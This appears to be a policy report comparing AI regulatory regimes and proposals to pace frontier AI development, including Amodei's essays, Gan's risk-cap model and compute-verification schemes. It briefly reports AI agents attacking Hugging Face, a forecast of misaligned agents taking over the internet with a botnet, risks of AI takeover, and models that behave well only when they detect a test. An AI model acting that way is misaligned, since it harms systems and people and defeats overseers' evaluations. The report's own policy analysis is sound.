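| Regime | Binding on developers? | Who is covered | Main requirements | Left open or for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Acceptable risk; older models until August 2027 |
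| California | Since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Tests and risk thresholds |
| New York | From January 2027 | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Acceptable risk |
| Illinois | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to the other states' | Independent audits, from 2028 |
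| US federal government | No | Developers that choose to take part | Early access for testing hacking skills; four layers of control | Any legislation |
| China | Since August 2023 | Services offered to the public | Security assessment, filing, labels | Models used only internally |
| Britain | No | Developers that let AISI test their models | None by law | A bill, after international principles |
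| Paris Call | No | Six countries and ten companies | Outside tests "where appropriate", shared alerts | Deadlines and risk limits |

### How each choice would fare under rapid and gradual progress

The American state laws best fit the gradual scenario, in which companies disclose what they know, officials learn from it, and legislators tighten the rules before the next large step in capability. In the rapid scenario, the reports would still arrive, and New York's short deadline would help. But a California official who read an alarming report could not use SB 53 to stop the model, and a new law might take a year or more. Illinois's first audits would examine models far more capable than those its legislators had in mind, probably with methods developed for weaker ones.

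The EU's regime could work in either scenario because the Commission can already restrict a model without a new law. If progress is rapid, the regime's weakness is the time an investigation takes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still gathering details in November. On the faster trend, time horizons would have doubled in those four months. If progress is gradual, the main risk is unnecessary work, because more ordinary models will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper, though the Commission can raise that threshold without a new statute.

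The federal executive order has the opposite strengths. Officials can test a model within weeks and move the threshold as models improve, which suits rapid progress in hacking skills. The order would fail if one developer declined to take part, or if the danger came from biology or from a model in internal use. Its light-touch approach also fits the gradual scenario less well than it appears to. The main benefit of waiting is that everyone learns, but the government's tests are classified, and it shares the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so independent researchers may learn little that would help them write a better standard.

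China's pass marks suit gradual progress in public chatbots because officials can revise the list of questions as services change. If progress is rapid, a company might keep the most dangerous models in-house for months before releasing them to the public, and the 2023 measures would not apply during that time.

Britain's plan and the international declarations depend most heavily on AI progressing gradually. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline, models would have improved for another year, and each country would still have to turn the agreement into law. If the rapid scenario happened first, AISI could detect a dangerous new skill, but Britain would have no AI statute requiring the developer to act on the finding.

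## Would slowing capability gains give safety science the time it needs?

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A company that paces its work keeps improving its models, which a halt would prevent. The company might train a new model, hold it back for two months of tests, and use fewer chips for the research that leads to the next one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve, with development going faster when security and institutions are ready and slower when they aren't. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents attack plans that nobody has proposed. Pacing and a halt can overlap, because some pacing plans begin with a temporary pause.

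### The employees' letter and OpenAI's position

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could make AI systems too capable for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 people across all the US frontier companies signed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

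The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing shows only that someone wants the option to do so. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

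OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted society to have time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, company or interest group, should determine the pace of AI. This is an argument for a law, but OpenAI could also use it to justify not slowing down until there is one.

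### Amodei's two essays

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because companies would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He may exaggerate the contrast, since few of the 477 safety papers in the LessWrong analysis needed a frontier model for their main result.

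Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. He thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. He also worries about the Hugging Face attack, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his forecast, and the attack doesn't show how quickly agents will gain such skills.

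He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

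In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter article, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
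- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies can't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The legal waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the main early stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.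 According to Parekh, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will lose control after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would postpone that by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Both results assume that research stops during each wait. Companies could continue research with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

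Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls even the safety standard that Anthropic wants its competitors to match "woefully inadequate", and says the company's strategy of leading by example also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

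### Preparing now and slowing down only if necessary

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress are more cautious about slowing AI development. They think it is still unclear how much automation will speed up AI research, and they consider slowing down a drastic step because AI could bring large benefits. But they want the government to prepare, since politicians who wait for a crisis may choose a bad policy. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also take computing power away from useful applications.

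Their version of pacing would begin with thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies would then have incentives to move resources into safety research, defences against attack, and applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures that they expect to do little harm even if the risks prove small. The measures serve seven goals, including making automated research more transparent and developing technology to verify compliance.

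One goal is to extend the US lead in AI. A reader objected that this would presumably mean accelerating the research that pacing is meant to slow. The conflict is smaller if the US extends its lead by restricting rivals' access to chips.

This approach depends on noticing the danger in time. Fist and Khan can't rule out capability jumps as large as the one in Claude Mythos arriving every week or even every day. At that speed, a government would need its thresholds and testers in place beforehand.

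### Four ways to slow a company down

In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published more specific plans in *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options with example figures.

| Option | Example | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | The government could impose it with little preparation | Companies could generate training data in advance, and people would still find ways to run models more efficiently |
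| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors can check the shares | Most of the extra time comes before models reach the most dangerous levels |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier | It slows development most when progress is fastest | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
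| Monthly risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company | It targets the danger itself and rewards safer designs | Companies or officials could put pressure on the assessors |

The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk cap, using either the compute shares or the lag along the way. It wants companies to publish their safety research because auditors can't easily distinguish it from capability research. A company that disguised capability work as safety work would then have to share the results with its competitors. The lag might also appeal to people who doubt that AI can greatly accelerate its own development. If they are right, using an older model would not slow a company down much.

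Existential risk here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Under a cap of 1% a month, three companies that each independently ran the maximum risk would together have about a 42% chance of causing such a catastrophe within 18 months. The group accepts a risk this high because it estimates the risk at full speed to be 75%. Its members acknowledge that the cap is enormously high by aviation standards.

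Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to establish a more durable policy. They want aggressive pacing to begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it today, but agree that pilots should begin immediately.

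### Gan's model of a risk cap and a deadline

A regulator would like to promise both that the danger will stay low and that a rival won't overtake the companies it regulates. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when it can keep both promises. His model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. A company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

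hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model, and k is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Without new safety knowledge, a slower company takes the same risky steps but spends more months running dangerous models. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk only if researchers learn enough during the extra time.

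In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may take at most 12 months longer, which leaves 30 months. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average.
2. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the final hazard is about 57 times too high.
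3. Safety knowledge must halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
4. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The total is 17.2 months before rounding.
5. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 30 months. The regulator then has to give up either the cap or the deadline.

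The 0.57 threshold is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. Gan therefore proposes that the company learn first and develop later. It devotes all its computing power to safety research for 12 months, during which that power quadruples, since it doubles every six months. The company can then follow its original development path, with every milestone exactly one year late. This takes one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

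Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan leaves open whether any policy could meet both if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. The benchmark uses the full assumed productivity, so the comparison, if anything, understates the benefit of learning first.

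The 8% result requires the company to serve no customers for 30 months, which would be very hard for a business that depends on revenue. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1% and also leaves an 8% risk at the assumed level.

Gan's results also show that a monthly cap can allow a lot of risk. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The learn-first policy does much better because its hazard is far below the cap for most of that time. A limit on total risk over the period would control the danger more directly.

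### What the model takes for granted

The inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month deadline from the AI Futures Project, along with its view that a good risk cap could reduce the risk to about 40%. He treats that reduction as the effect of a year's pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Because the scenario assumes that extra time helps, its results can show how much safety research would have to achieve but can't be evidence that extra time helps.

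Other forecasters expect much less danger. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He finds the same 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds at lower risks, but only because he lowers the cap in proportion.

The basic scenario assumes that early safety knowledge works just as well for later models. If half of it loses its value as capabilities rise, the learn-first policy requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumed. This concern is realistic because AISI has already found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

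Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rule is. Gan models the rival only as a fixed deadline, so it can't respond to what the company does. In the basic scenario, the danger ends when the final model is complete. Each of these assumptions could fail, and a regulator has little control over whether several of them hold.

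### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Regulators may also be unsure how companies learn about a technology's dangers. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by developing a technology and by waiting. Development risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the benefits. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if new evidence shows that the technology is too dangerous.

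Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how quickly a company may advance and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that it is robust, meaning that it protects society even if the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants. It is also the only robust rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A fixed nine-month lag would stay the same even if researchers found the danger to be much greater or smaller than expected.

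Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because researchers learned a great deal from further scaling and it caused no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An adaptive limit also needs trustworthy evidence, because a regulator might raise the limit at the wrong time if models behave well only when they detect a test.

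### Whether rivals would catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. The group also argues that racing might not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government.

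Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, emphasises computing power instead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If he is right, American companies could slow down and still speed up again later if China came close. This argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

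Carlsmith argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

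Suppose your country values a world it leads at 100, a world the rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75, and extinction at 0. These values are invented. If your country gets there first whenever it rushes, the expected values are:

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Your country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

Your country does better to match its rival, whether the rival rushes or holds back. But if your country thinks a world led by the rival is worth 0 and a shared world 50, holding back together is worth only 45, and it would rush in both cases. The argument for restraint therefore depends on how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be, as well as on the danger of AI. A government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever its rival does.

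Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation, because a national government can make every company slow down together. A single company can also use its lead for safety work, but it gains only as much time as it is ahead. He warns that international restraint could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian states. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow AI development, and opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

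### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all pacing rules depend on companies reporting how they use their computing power and auditors verifying the reports. Otherwise, a company could obey a rule on the computers that auditors see and break it on others. This applies even to waiting periods, which don't mention computing power.

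Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals. Classification is the hard part, and they admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research and that many cases are borderline. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes an obvious loophole, but it could discourage useful safety work that happens to make models more capable.

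Anthropic's 14-day wait raises the same problem, because someone has to decide which research aims to improve capabilities. Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model is safe enough for that work.

Embedded auditors and legal penalties might be enough to check companies within the United States, but countries would need stronger checks on one another. The AI Futures Project recommends developing hardware that can verify how chips are used, and limiting "dark compute", meaning computing power that an agreement's monitoring doesn't cover.

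### Delayed benefits and the interests of leading companies

Slowing AI could postpone medical advances that would save lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan reply that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because companies could use the freed chips and staff to spread existing AI more widely. This would help patients who can benefit from existing models, but not those who need a discovery that only a later model could make. Gan's figures for lost services don't settle the question either, because he doesn't convert a lower risk of catastrophe into the same units.

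Pacing could also protect the leading companies, because they have less reason to fear being overtaken if a rule holds every frontier developer to the same speed. Amodei proposed his rules less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. But the rules would mainly bind the leading companies, and Amodei opposes any weakening of their existing liability for harm. The AI Futures Project, which has no frontier model to sell, supports stronger limits.

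The choice of rule affects which companies benefit. A requirement to devote 70% of computing power to serving customers would favour companies that already have many customers over start-ups, which might have few. A rule that covered only companies at the frontier would avoid this, but a newcomer could then advance quickly until the rule applied to it.

### Whether the extra time would be wasted

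In Gan's model, slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, slowing down through minimum compute shares raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because more of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

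The timing of a pause matters even when safety research works. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause at the start, with research staff and chips moved to safety, reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, and pausing later does no better. But if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is just after month nine. Researchers don't know which case is closer to the truth.

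A pause can also leave companies with unused chips, which could cause a sudden burst of progress when the pause ends. Using those chips to serve customers or do safety research would leave fewer of them idle, but companies could still redirect all of them to capabilities later.

Researchers could use the extra time to repair known faults, improve monitoring and secure model weights. They also need better tests for loss of control, but those may not come any faster just because companies have freed more chips.

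### What pacing would change about the timing of standards

Suppose slowing capability gains lengthened the doubling time of AI time horizons from four months to eight. Over the 41 months that the first European standard under the AI Act took, time horizons would grow about 35-fold instead of about 1,200-fold. Over the ten months that the EU's code of practice took, they would grow 2.4-fold instead of 5.7-fold. The slowdown would make a quickly written code much easier to keep relevant, but a standard that took 41 months would still lag far behind capabilities.

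A one-year delay would be long enough to draft such a code, but would cover less than a third of the time needed for the European standard. Regulators would therefore have to start writing before the delay or use a faster process. They would also need to update the tests during the delay, because capabilities would keep improving.

Pacing is itself a binding rule, so it needs definitions, auditors and penalties. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause almost immediately but would need longer to prepare a risk cap. Legislators could begin by requiring verified reports on computing power. Larsen and Dean expect a reporting system that companies have already tested to make later pacing rules faster to write and easier to apply.
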